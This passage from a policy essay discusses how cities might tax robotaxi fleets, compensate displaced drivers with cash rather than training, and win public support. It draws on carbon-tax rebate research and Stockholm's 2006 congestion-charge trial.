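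Raising the limit to 600 cars would triple the revenue from the mileage tax, but the company would still pay only one permit fee. The drivers' share would rise to about $2.8 million a year. But the fleet would do the work of about 930 full-time drivers, so the amount per driver would drop to about $3,100. To protect drivers as fleets grew, a city would need to charge the permit fee per car or raise the mileage tax rate.

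The Institute for Progress also wanted the federal government to pay displaced drivers in cash instead of funding training. Most drivers work part time, and their skills vary, so one course won't suit them all. The institute pointed to Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers who lose their jobs to imports. Complicated rules and waits of several months kept that program's help from reaching people. The institute would limit payments to people who already relied on driving for most of their income, so that nobody would start driving just to collect the money.

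### Whether sharing the gains wins votes

Washington's bill included a tax, money for transit, training for drivers and a promise of equal service, and it still failed. Hochul's proposal also included a fee, though a much smaller one. In both cases, the measures may have won over some people, but not enough. Drivers had little reason to trade a job for a training course, and the promise of equal service would have appealed to residents of Congress Heights only if they believed a car would really come.

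Carbon taxes provide stronger evidence, because some governments return the revenue directly to households. *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (Mildenberger and colleagues, 2022) studied two countries that did this, Canada and Switzerland. Many people didn't know they were getting a rebate or greatly underestimated it. When the researchers told people how much they received, support rose modestly in Switzerland, but in Canada the information may have deepened the divide between political parties.

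A robotaxi fee would raise much less per resident than a carbon tax, and most of the money would go into a transit budget. If households can overlook a payment made directly to them, few voters are likely to notice a slightly better-funded bus network. A city might do better to spend the money on something visible, such as a new night bus with a label on its side stating that the fee funds it.

Stockholm won support for a charge on driving into the city by letting people experience it before they voted. Most residents opposed the charge at first, but after a trial lasting about seven months in 2006, a narrow majority of the city's voters backed it in a referendum. Traffic had fallen enough that even people who never paid the charge could see the difference. A city could also hold a trial of robotaxis before a vote, but if rides cost $20 and were available only in a few central districts,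 most voters would experience only the extra traffic.
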